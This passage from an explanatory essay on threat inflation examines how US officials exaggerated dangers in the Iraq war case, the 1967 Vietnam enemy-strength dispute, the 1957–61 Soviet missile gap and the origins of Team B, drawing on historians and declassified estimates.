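- circular arguments, such as using Hussein's hostility to prove that he had weapons and the weapons to prove that he was hostile

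He finds all four in the administration's case, which rested on four claims about Hussein.

Officials said they could not rely on the threat of retaliation to stop Hussein from attacking Americans. Condoleezza Rice, who became Bush's national security adviser, had written in 2000 that any Iraqi weapons of mass destruction would be unusable, because using them would bring "national obliteration". In their October 2002 estimate, the intelligence agencies also judged an unprovoked attack on the United States with such weapons unlikely. Kaufmann found no serious attempt by officials to explain why a nuclear-armed Hussein would ignore American power.

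Officials also linked Hussein to al-Qaeda. The most striking evidence was an alleged meeting in Prague in April 2001 between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohammed Atta, who later flew the first plane into the World Trade Center. The story came from one informant, whom Czech intelligence did not find credible, and the FBI and CIA concluded that no meeting had taken place. Vice President Cheney still called the report credible in September 2002. A year later, President Bush said there was no evidence that Hussein had been involved in the attacks.

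The nuclear claims mattered most, because only a nuclear attack could frighten Americans more than 11 September had. Cheney said that Iraq had "reconstituted its nuclear weapons program" and would get a weapon "fairly soon". The CIA thought Iraq would need at least four to eight years to make enough nuclear material for a weapon. Officials pointed to 120,000 aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which they said were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Analysts at the departments of Energy and State did not believe the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq had given up that alloy for centrifuges before 1991, the tubes had a coating that suited rockets, and the order was far too large for an enrichment plant.

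In his State of the Union address in January 2003, Bush said that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Almost a year earlier, the CIA had looked into the story, which concerned Niger, and doubted it. While the speech was being written, a member of Rice's staff asked a CIA expert to confirm the claim. The expert declined but agreed that the British had once reported it, and Bush attributed it to them. One of the documents behind the story carried the signature of a minister who had left office eleven years before.

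The claims about chemical and biological weapons were less far-fetched. Iraq had owned such weapons, had obstructed inspectors until 1998, and could have hidden a small factory fairly easily. Many independent experts thought it probably had active programmes. Officials exaggerated mainly by presenting a probable threat as certain, much as the planner did with the odds of mining. Bush said in September 2002 that Iraq possessed these weapons, while a Defense Intelligence Agency report then in circulation said there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making or stockpiling chemical ones.

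The October 2002 estimate was already wrong about Iraq's weapons before officials exaggerated it, so Kaufmann goes too far when he says that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies. But an honest mistake by the agencies can't explain why officials released a version that supported their case and withheld about forty caveats and dissents, which the public did not see until July 2003.

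Some of the evidence came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that hoped to benefit from Hussein's fall. It provided defectors who told stories about his weapons, and the American government paid for the information. When CIA and Pentagon analysts called these sources unreliable, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld set up a separate office that took them more seriously.

### Why nobody corrected the claims

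Kaufmann disputes the theory that open debate in a democracy works like a market and weeds out bad arguments for war. The first reason he gives for the failure of debate over Iraq is that the administration changed the subject. Before 2002, most American experts discussed whether the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most thought it could. The administration instead asked whether Hussein might attack Americans at home, directly or through terrorists.

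Changing the subject can turn a minority into a majority even if nobody changes their mind about the old question. If sixty of a hundred legislators think Iraq can be kept from attacking its neighbours, a proposal for war fails by 60 votes to 40. If twenty of those sixty are then persuaded that an attack on an American city is the more important danger, and won't risk it, the proposal passes 60 to 40. Kaufmann takes this idea from the political scientist William Riker, who used it to explain how the Republicans won power in 1860 after slavery had split the Democrats.

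Congress did little to test the new argument. More than thirty senators and a hundred representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, but according to Kaufmann, none of them questioned officials' claims about Hussein's intentions or his nuclear programme. In October, 77 senators and 296 representatives voted to authorise force. Democrats were divided, and many were afraid of looking weak.

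Journalists depended heavily on officials. Fairness & Accuracy In Reporting, a left-leaning media watchdog, counted 393 sources in two weeks of television network news about Iraq in early 2003. More than half were American officials. Only 4 percent were sceptical Americans, and half of those were people interviewed on the street. Independent experts disagreed, and broadcasters could find a think-tank analyst who supported the war for every critic.

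Doubters inside the government had better information but were less free to use it. They could leak, at some risk to their careers, and far more did so after the invasion than before. The best outside check came from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. By 7 March 2003 they had visited 141 sites and reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Cheney replied on television that the agency's head was wrong. In a December 2002 poll, Americans said by 52 percent to 36 percent that they would trust the administration over the inspectors.

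### Was it the presidency or the shock of 11 September?

Four of Kaufmann's five causes are permanent features of American government: leaders can change the subject, presidents control secret intelligence, the public gives presidents the benefit of the doubt on security, and the press and opposition are weak in comparison. The fifth is the shock of 11 September. Krebs and Kaufmann debated how much each cause mattered in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005).

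Ronald Krebs gave the 11 September attacks far more weight. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can remember an example, and after the attacks every American could remember one. Krebs argued that Americans began to think about what was possible instead of probable, so a worst case that the administration itself considered unlikely became a sufficient reason for war. Democrats kept quiet, whether or not they believed the president, because no available argument would have worked. Calling Hussein a minor figure, for instance, would have contradicted years of policy that both parties had supported.

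Daniel Nexon, a political scientist who largely agreed with Krebs, warned in Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005) that this reasoning could become circular if it took the opposition's failure as proof that no opposition could have succeeded. Better organised opponents might have found an argument that worked. Nexon also thought that some Democrats shared the public's fear and did not simply lack a reply.

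Polling figures in Kaufmann's original article partly answer Krebs. Support for an invasion fell from 74 percent in November 2001 to about 50 percent by August 2002, then rose during the administration's campaign, reaching 66 percent in March 2003. If the shock of the attacks alone had been responsible, support should have kept falling as they receded into the past. The attacks may still have been necessary, because the same campaign might have persuaded far fewer people in 2000. Kaufmann admits he can't settle this from a single case.

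In *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), Jane Cramer, co-editor of the book on the politics of fear, argues that neither presidential power nor public fear accounts for the failure. Cramer emphasises a norm that patriots support the use of force, which led Democrats to vote for the war to avoid looking weak on security.

These disagreements affect which remedies would work. Kaufmann wanted fewer political appointees in the intelligence agencies and longer terms for their heads, and he warned that a new director of national intelligence might bring the agencies under closer political control. Congress created the post anyway. If Krebs is right, protecting analysts from political pressure would help less than Kaufmann hoped, because a frightened public would discount reassuring estimates even if it could read them.

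### Did officials believe it?

Robert Jervis, who studied misperception in foreign policy for decades, thought the case for war with Iraq came less from deceit than from a failure to question assumptions. Sarah Kreps contrasts this view with Kaufmann's in a 2011 review of Thrall and Cramer's book. Hussein had used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds, tried for decades to build a nuclear bomb, and repeatedly obstructed inspectors, which made it easy for almost everyone to believe his weapons programmes were still active. Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon add that common mental biases tend to favour hawks. For example, people discount a concession because an enemy offered it, so Iraq's cooperation with inspectors in 2003 could easily look like another trick.

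Misperception accounts well for the belief in chemical weapons, which many critics of the administration shared, but much less well for Cheney's repeating the Prague story after the FBI and the CIA had rejected it. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as "the one issue that everyone could agree on". Kaufmann takes this as close to an admission that they chose the argument for its political use. The remark also fits officials who sincerely believed in several reasons for war and picked the one that would unite a divided government, as Lowi would expect.

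Historians still disagree about the war's underlying aim. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. One holds that the administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and their possible transfer to terrorists. The other holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Officials exaggerated a danger they really feared if the first school is right, but the danger was more a way to sell the war if the second is. Kaufmann's evidence about what officials said and withheld is compatible with either view.

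### Do officials create public fear or follow it?

The political scientist John Mueller doubts that leaders are so good at frightening people. He argues that officials follow public fear more than they create it, because voters punish politicians who play down a danger the public already feels. In *Embracing Threatlessness*, he repeats his earlier judgment that every foreign threat the country came to accept as significant in recent decades was eventually exaggerated.

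Some of the Iraq polling supports him. Kreps points out that most Americans favoured a war before the administration began to argue for one, although they generally wanted allies. Officials also did not have to invent the belief that Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. In surveys that began in February 2002, more than half of the public thought that he already had them, and nearly everyone thought that he was building them.

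The National Interest's *Democrats and the Iraq War* argues the opposite, that the sales campaign directly changed people's beliefs, including those of many Democrats. The best evidence for this is the share of Americans willing to invade without allies or United Nations approval, which rose from 20 percent in June 2002 to 45 percent in August and 55 percent in March 2003. But most of the increase had come by the August poll, which appears to predate Cheney's first major speech for the war, on 26 August, by several days. The campaign probably did more to persuade Americans to fight without allies than to convince them that Hussein was dangerous.

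### When interest makes a threat look smaller

The same incentives can produce threat deflation, or presenting a danger as smaller than the evidence supports because alarm would hurt the speaker's interests. Friedman lists four situations in which a president has reason to do this. A president who wants to cut the military budget may stress how safe the country is, and one who wants to end a war may play down the enemy. One who must take money from programmes against an old threat to address a new one may play down the old threat. A president who wants a war will exaggerate the enemy but play down the dangers of the fighting, as the Bush administration did when it predicted a short and cheap occupation of Iraq.

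Military officers faced this kind of pressure in a dispute over enemy numbers in Vietnam. In 1967 the American command in Saigon was telling reporters that it faced about 299,000 enemy personnel and was wearing them down. CIA analysts, especially Sam Adams, had studied captured documents and thought the true number was far higher, perhaps 500,000 or more. Most of the difference came from part-time village militia and political organisers, whom the command had counted poorly or wanted to leave out.

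By August, the agencies' draft estimate put the enemy total at 420,000 to 431,000. General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander in Saigon, objected in a cable that reporters would seize on the increase after the command had spent months projecting an image of success. He wanted the militia removed from the count. The CIA's director accepted most of the command's position in September. The final estimate, in November 1967, gave the enemy's military strength as 223,000 to 248,000. It listed 75,000 to 85,000 political organisers separately and gave no current figure for the militia.

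The command had a serious argument for leaving the militia out of the count, since many of its members were old people, women or teenagers who had few weapons and rarely took part in attacks. The CIA's analysts answered that the militia planted mines and booby traps, which killed and wounded many Americans. Officers could have honestly disagreed about whether to count them. But Abrams's cable also objected to how the number would look in the newspapers, and press coverage had no bearing on how many people were fighting.

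Budgets alone don't explain why the command wanted the lower figure. The command had asked Washington for many more troops that spring, and a larger enemy would have helped justify them. But it had also promised progress, and a higher count would have made that promise look false. Less than three months after the agencies issued the lower figures, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet Offensive.

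## Why did American estimates of Soviet missiles run so high from 1957 to 1961?

In December 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that by about mid-1961 the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to American cities. In mid-1961 it had four.

The desire for money probably does not fully explain the high estimates. The Air Force, which is usually said to have exaggerated to get money for its own missiles and bombers, did want the money and made the highest forecasts. But the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, made forecasts that were nearly as high.

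### The bomber gap

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about aircraft. At a Moscow air show on 13 July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 new Bison long-range bombers, and Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes how the forecasts then grew, in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the missile gap. Analysts worked out the Moscow factory's floor space from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that a second factory would open. From this they forecast about 500 bombers within four or five years. American planners thought the Soviet Union would need about that many to attack its targets in the United States, and according to Kaplan, analysts readily believed any evidence that fitted this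 supposed need.

A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor found the flaw in the Air Force's estimate of Bison production by reading the planes' tail numbers. The Air Force assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. The economists found planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that each batch held five planes and that the factory was making about half as many as the Air Force thought. The Air Force reasonably objected that the sample was small. Army intelligence, whose service competed with the Air Force for money, sided with the CIA.

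The economists were right. Garthoff reports that forecasts made between 1955 and 1957 reached 700 or 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. Cold War historian Timothy Naftali said in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the Soviet air force had fooled the attachés by flying the same planes past them repeatedly. Kaplan treats this as an unconfirmed theory.

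### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

In their first forecasts, made between October 1954 and March 1957, the agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff considers nearly right. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October. By 11 December, the agencies expected the missiles to be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing paper *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

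The launches also let analysts keep their old assumption about Soviet aims, because they could now explain the missing bombers by supposing that the money had gone into missiles. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" in its forecast and kept the figure of 500.

The December estimate itself, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), suggests a slightly different origin. To test whether the Soviet economy could afford a large missile force, the CIA worked through an example with 500 missiles and 50 launching facilities, both figures "selected arbitrarily". It put the cost at about 2.5 billion dollars if the missiles travelled on trains and 3.5 billion if they stood in strong underground launchers, and judged that the Soviet Union could afford either. The CIA admitted that it had no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning this programme, and no direct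 evidence of launching sites or of preparations for mass production. Kaplan may still be right about the number, since something could have prompted the CIA to pick 500 even for an arbitrary example.

Strictly speaking, 500 missiles was a worst-case estimate, because the writers said only that the Soviet Union could probably have that many within two or three years of its first working missiles. But they also believed that it would seek "a substantial ICBM capability as rapidly as possible", and a footnote defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. Together, the two statements amounted to a forecast that the Soviet Union probably would have 500 missiles in that time.

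No agency objected to the figure, but the Army's intelligence chief dissented on the missile's range, and the Joint Staff's intelligence chief doubted that proper ICBM tests had begun.

The table compares the main forecasts in Garthoff's history with what the Soviet Union deployed. The deployment figures for 1961 and 1963 come from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a once-secret history by the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter. The later ones are Garthoff's.

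| Source and date of forecast | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies, December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| Highest figure in the August 1960 estimate | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | 91 |
| Air Force, December 1960 | Up to 950 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| CIA, June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | Up to 1,450 by mid-1966 | Not reached until 1971 |

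Soviet deployment levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, before a new generation of missiles arrived.

### Where each agency stood

The agencies began to disagree formally about missile numbers in an estimate they approved in February 1960. Garthoff ranks the Air Force's estimates highest over the whole period, with the State Department's and the Joint Staff's close behind, the CIA's in the middle, and the Army's and Navy's lowest.

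The next table shows how this order developed. The February 1960 figures come from the estimate itself, published as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The August 1960 figures come mainly from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the June 1961 figures come from Bird and Bird's collection.

| Agency | For mid-1961, made February 1960 | For mid-1961, made August 1960 | For mid-1961, made June 1961 | For mid-1963, made August 1960 |
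|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 185 | 200 | At least 120 | 700 |
| State Department | Near 200 | 150 to 200 | 75 to 125 | 400 to 700 |
| CIA | 140 to 200 | 150 | 50 to 100 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 140 | 50 | "A few" | 200 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 4 | 91 |

The Joint Staff took the same position as the State Department in both 1960 estimates. The figures in the June 1961 column were essentially estimates of the Soviet force at the time. The Air Force said that at least 120 Soviet missiles were ready that month.

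In February 1960, the agencies' forecasts of how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961 ranged from 140 to 200. The actual number was 4, so the forecasts were much closer to one another than to the truth. By August, they ranged from 50 to 200. Rivalry between the services could explain much of the disagreement in August, but it can't so easily explain the earlier overestimate, which the Army and Navy shared.

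However, agreement between agencies was weaker evidence than it looked. For most of the 1950s the military services supplied the information on Soviet forces, and the office that drafted the estimates depended on the Air Force for information on bombers and long-range missiles. The Air Force's interest could therefore have shaped the figure the agencies shared before anyone disagreed with it.

Nobody had counted any deployed missiles. The agencies got the low end of the February range by assuming that one factory was producing missiles, and the high end by assuming that two were. They also calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to destroy the bases of Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would deliver most American nuclear weapons. Most agencies thought this would take 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961. They doubted that Soviet leaders would pay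 for a crash programme on that scale.

The Air Force thought the Soviet missile was more accurate and reliable, so it believed that 185 would be enough to do severe damage to the bases. Its figure for mid-1961 was therefore no higher than the State Department's, even though it saw more danger. The others thought the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if war seemed certain, but the Air Force thought it wanted "decisive military superiority". That aim gave Soviet leaders no obvious point at which to stop, and the Air Force forecast 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964.

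By August the argument had become bitter. The new estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter thought served the short-term interests of the services concerned. The differences mattered to defence planners. According to the Air Force's figures, Soviet missiles could destroy most of Strategic Air Command's bases by mid-1961. The CIA's figures put that date late in the year. According to the Army and Navy's figures, the missiles could destroy American cities but not the bombers that would strike back.

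### What did a silent test range mean?

American radar and other sensors could detect Soviet missile tests, but not factories or launchers. By the summer of 1958 they had recorded only six ICBM tests, and then none for months. According to Garthoff, the Air Force took the pause to mean that the missile had no problems and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it. Analysts at the CIA, Army and Navy thought that Soviet engineers had unsolved problems, which could also explain the pause.

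Six tests were very few for a finished missile. Convair, which built the American Atlas ICBM, expected to need at least 20 before it could call a missile reliable. One of its executives, Thomas Lanphier, told Senator Stuart Symington in 1958 that the CIA was missing Soviet tests. In August the two men met Allen Dulles, the CIA's director. Lanphier argued that a country about to deploy 100 missiles must have fired more than six, so the CIA's count had to be wrong. A committee under an Air Force colonel looked for the missing tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's informants had counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier was right that six tests were too few for a country about to deploy 100 missiles, but the error was in the forecast of 100 missiles.

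In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts advised Dulles that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash effort. They had expected 20 to 30 ICBM tests since the previous November and had seen 15. They still thought 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962.

The Air Force had earlier taken a lull in Soviet missile tests as evidence of deployment. When tests became more frequent in 1959, most of the other agencies took that as evidence of mass production. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that February of mass-producing ICBMs. In a 1960 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the agencies wrote that the faster rate of firing made his boast more credible.

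### How photographs settled the question

The agencies also searched for launching sites. Early in 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It rated 4 others as possible, left 12 undecided, and doubted or rejected the rest. A CIA analyst calculated that a large missile force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, whose activity should have been hard to hide. But American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the missiles could have been in areas not yet photographed.

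On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected ICBM sites, and American flights over the Soviet Union ended. In August an American satellite returned its first usable film. That mission produced more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights.

Showing that the missiles were not there took another year, because finding none in one forest did not rule them out in others. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed. That summer, satellite photographs showed two real ICBM complexes and revealed that many other suspected sites were something else or had barely been started. On 21 September, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate of current strength to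 between 10 and 25 launchers.

The Soviet Union took a long time to deploy its missile because the missile was huge, needed large support facilities, and used a fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a review that the CIA officer Howard Stoertz wrote in 1968, concludes that in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of these missiles and wait for a better model. The American agencies had assumed that if the Soviet Union was testing a missile, it would deploy that missile in large numbers.

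### How much does the Air Force's interest explain?

Kaplan points out that a large Soviet missile force helped the Air Force's budget in two ways. It gave American bombers and missiles more targets, and it would destroy more of those bombers and missiles in a surprise attack, so the United States would need extra to make up for the losses.

The Air Force's behaviour from 1960 onwards fits this explanation better than its early forecasts do. Between February and August 1960, the Air Force raised its forecast for mid-1961, while the Army and Navy cut theirs by almost two-thirds. It also kept a long list of suspected launching sites to itself until the agencies' missile committee demanded it, so Stoertz's statement that the agencies shared all their evidence is true of this list only after that demand. Strategic Air Command's intelligence officers showed audiences pictures of barns and monasteries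 where the Soviet Union might be hiding missiles. When the other agencies cut their figures in September 1961, the Air Force dissented again and predicted that the Soviet Union would deploy the old missile while waiting for the new one.

The services disagreed about bombers in much the same way. In the February 1960 estimate, the majority projected 130 Soviet heavy bombers for mid-1963, the Air Force 200 and the Army 75. An honest difference in reading the evidence might explain an unusual figure for one weapon, but it would not so easily explain why the Air Force's figures were the highest, and the Army's the lowest or close to it, for both missiles and bombers.

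The State Department's high estimates are the main difficulty for this account. In February 1960 its intelligence bureau put Soviet strength near the top of the agreed range. The department had no missiles to buy, and the administration it served was denying that there would be any missile gap, so a low estimate would have suited it better politically. In June 1961 the bureau's figures were still higher than the CIA's.

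Not all Air Force officers put their service's interest first. Colonel Earl McFarland, who headed the committee that demanded the list of sites, and Major Robert Wills, who took over the search for launching sites, both belonged to the Air Force. A member of the search group recalls in the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that its members put aside their agencies' positions. He worked for the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, and was praising his own group. Still, an Air Force officer helped to discredit many of the sites on which the Air Force's case depended.

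Stoertz told the historian John Prados that the CIA also had a stake in the estimates. The armed services had treated military intelligence as their own until the mid-1950s, and the CIA wanted a share of the work. This gave CIA analysts good reason to look for mistakes in the Air Force's figures, though the agency had no interest in any particular number. The analysts had already found one mistake by using the serial numbers on the tails of Bison bombers.

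### Leaks, columnists and the 1960 election

The highest figures reached the public most easily. Kaplan writes that some Air Force intelligence officers feared in 1958 that the CIA's low count of Soviet tests would endanger their own missile programme, and began to say that somebody was hiding tests from Dulles. Lanphier, whose employer hoped to build more missiles, told Symington the story. He had been Symington's assistant when Symington was secretary of the Air Force. Symington, a Democrat preparing to run for president, could use the charge against the Republican administration.

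Later that August, Symington told President Eisenhower that the CIA was misleading him. Eisenhower replied that the senator's informants couldn't know everything that senior officials knew. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap. But he could not explain his doubts in public without revealing the U-2 flights, which were secret even from Congress.

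Naftali says that the Air Force also leaked its estimates to the press, and that the columnist Joseph Alsop based his warnings on the most extreme of them. The Air Force's figures also dominated at RAND, a research institute it funded. After 1958 RAND no longer received the agencies' joint estimates. Its analysts checked their conclusions by assuming an attack with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which they considered low. They didn't know that some agencies expected 50, so they could repeat an inflated figure and sincerely believe it.

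John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign. The NSA memoir defends him by saying he was only reflecting the agencies' estimates. This is largely true, since Stoertz confirms that the official forecast had hardly changed by election day. But the agencies did not publish their figures, and it was politicians who compared Soviet forces with American ones. Those attacking Eisenhower had no reason to dwell on the Army and Navy's doubts.

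Kennedy later joked about the missile gap. In a secret White House recording, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, blames the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon", and Kennedy answers that he was one of those who spread it. Even in private, neither man accused the officers of lying. Four days after the agencies cut their estimate in September 1961, Alsop wrote that the Soviet Union had well under 50 ICBMs. A columnist who cared only about helping the Air Force would have had little reason to report this.

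### Caution, and the price of a lower number

Garthoff blames the overestimates mainly on missing information and on the estimators' habit of choosing a high figure as a precaution. That habit explains the State Department's high estimates better than budget interests do. In a footnote to the June 1961 estimate, Roger Hilsman, the head of the department's intelligence bureau, asked that the estimate give the largest force the Soviet Union could have as well as the probable one. Hilsman worked for Kennedy, who had won an election partly on the missile gap, but the bureau had also favored high estimates under Eisenhower.

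Caution of this kind was prudent as long as the estimators were thinking of the country, but in January 1960 they gained a reason to fear for themselves. The new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. A week later Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic senator in charge of the hearing, opened it by announcing that his committees meant to "interrogate" Dulles about why the basis of the estimates had changed. Dulles spent the afternoon under hostile questioning for a change that a critic of worst-case estimates would want.

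Parkinson and Potter write that this hearing influenced the next several estimates. It certainly led Dulles to assign about 30 analysts to the problem full time, but its effect on the numbers is less clear. Six months later, the CIA's forecast for mid-1961 was 150, within the range it had accepted in February, and its forecast for mid-1963 was 400, the midpoint of the earlier range. The CIA had neither raised nor lowered its figures, although the Army and Navy, using the same evidence, had cut their mid-1961 forecast from 140 to 50 over the same six months. Fear of another hearing would explain why the CIA didn't lower its figures, but ordinary reluctance to abandon a published figure would explain it equally well.

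Estimating high as a precaution had larger consequences than the estimators expected. The United States went on to build about 1,000 ICBMs, even after it knew it was ahead. According to Naftali, Kennedy asked McNamara why the country needed so many when the Soviet Union had so few. The answer was political, since no president wanted to risk being behind in four years if the Soviet Union suddenly began building missiles faster. Kaplan thinks the American missiles may have encouraged the Soviet Union to build as many, though he notes that others think it would have done so anyway.

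### Was it an honest mistake?

The estimators knew they had little information about Soviet missiles. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in a briefing note for Dulles that the evidence on production and deployment was so thin that his staff would have preferred to give no figures. They gave them because the ICBM was too important to leave out and military planners needed figures to work with.

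Analysts then filled the gap in the evidence with assumptions. According to Stoertz's review, they had just watched Sputnik, knew that the Soviet Union had cut back its bombers, and concluded that a lack of evidence for missile sites didn't mean there were none. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake because he wanted Americans to think him stronger than he was. Prados adds that a Soviet spy on the Joint Staff had access to the American estimates, so Khrushchev could learn how well the bluff was working. In a June 1959 CIA paper, Proctor and a colleague accepted Khrushchev's claim of mass production as fact.

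Sputnik cannot explain why the overestimates lasted so long. According to Stoertz, the estimators deliberately backed away from their 1957 forecasts in relatively gradual steps. Prados points out that they did not reduce the threat they forecast even when the Soviet ICBM programme stopped testing for more than six months. Some of the error in 1959 and 1960 was therefore left over from an earlier estimate that its writers no longer fully believed.

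If the agencies made honest mistakes, we would expect some of their other estimates to be too low. Garthoff reports that in the 1950s they underestimated Soviet military manpower early in the decade, the medium bomber force from 1954 to 1957, and supplies of uranium for weapons. They overestimated Soviet submarines, fighter aircraft and aircraft carriers. Garthoff traces most of these errors to the military services. The low estimates of medium bombers are especially hard to explain by budget motives, because the Air Force had as much reason to exaggerate those bombers as any other Soviet aircraft.

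Defenders of the estimators often add that they underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, during the very years of the missile gap. The estimates give this only weak support. In February 1960 the agencies forecast 250 medium-range missiles on launchers by mid-1961 and no more after that. When they cut the ICBM figure in September 1961, they wrote that the new information "strongly supports" their estimate of medium-range strength. If they had the medium-range figures too low, they hadn't yet noticed, and the error would have to lie mainly in their forecasts for later years. (They also missed much of the Soviet ICBM build-up of the later 1960s, which became part of the argument for Team B.)

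British analysts had very similar raw intelligence to the Americans, and perhaps exactly the same, yet their estimates of Soviet ICBMs in the same years were closer to the truth. The estimates differed because the two countries' analysts made different assumptions about the Soviet Union, so the evidence alone did not justify expecting hundreds of missiles by 1961. The British were not simply better at the work, since for most of the period they did relatively poorly on medium-range missiles, the ones that could reach Britain. Both countries' agencies were slow to change a view once they had formed it.

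The comparison alone can't show why American analysts assumed what they did, because Air Force budgets, fear of underestimating the Soviets and the shock of Sputnik could each have led them to the same assumptions. Together with the State Department's figures, it suggests that a shared belief about Soviet aims, held with some caution, produced most of the error up to early 1960. The Air Force's interest in its budget better explains why its forecasts kept rising afterwards and why its figures were the ones that reached senators and newspapers.

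The Army and Navy's low estimates were the closest to the truth, but these services also had budgets to protect. They were competing with Air Force missiles for money, and the Navy was about to launch submarines with nuclear missiles of its own. Stoertz told Prados that the two older services had a more mature outlook, a view Kaplan calls "kind of nonsense". Navy intelligence also had a poor reputation because its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously in 1960, partly because they could see what the Army and Navy stood to gain from them.

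## Was Team B in 1976 threat inflation or a fair correction?

American intelligence agencies predicted far too many Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, then far too few for most of the 1960s. In 1976 Team B, a panel of mostly outside experts, blamed the low estimates on a naive view of what Soviet leaders wanted, and described a much more dangerous Soviet Union. Its criticism of the agencies' reasoning was partly fair, but most of the dangers it described never appeared. Its sponsors had also picked members known for their pessimism, so their pessimistic conclusion was weak evidence.

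### The underestimates of the 1960s

The table compares the agencies' forecasts of Soviet ICBMs with the number of launchers the Soviet Union later had. Both sets of figures come from Garthoff.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400 to 700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500 to 1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
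| October 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The agencies did better with forecasts for the next year or two. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, they underestimated Soviet launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated them in the 1950s, but the error was a far smaller share of the Soviet force because the force had grown so much.

The low forecasts depended on an assumption about Soviet aims. In 1964 the agencies agreed that the Soviet Union would not try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers, and they held this view for the next four years. They thought Soviet leaders would settle for enough missiles to deter an attack. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs to do it.

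Budget interests don't explain the error. The Air Force had made the highest forecasts during the missile gap, and it still had missiles and bombers to pay for in 1964. Yet in its dissent that year, it predicted only 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970, also far below the actual number.

The agencies had found their main mistake before Team B met. *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*, an internal review of February 1976 that Garthoff reprints in part, concludes that the estimators had underrated the political, institutional and military pressures in Moscow to keep building. They had also failed to foresee how much more weight the new Soviet missiles would carry. But they had overestimated Soviet missile defence, expecting it to cover many places besides Moscow. In the late 1960s they thought the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 defensive missile launchers, but in 1972 it had 64.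 If the agencies had simply been playing down the Soviet threat, they would not have made that error.

### How Team B came about

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of scientists, business leaders and former officials, called for a rival assessment because it thought the National Intelligence Estimates were understating the progress of Soviet weapons. In August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, wrote to President Ford to propose a "competitive analysis". The main account of what followed is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

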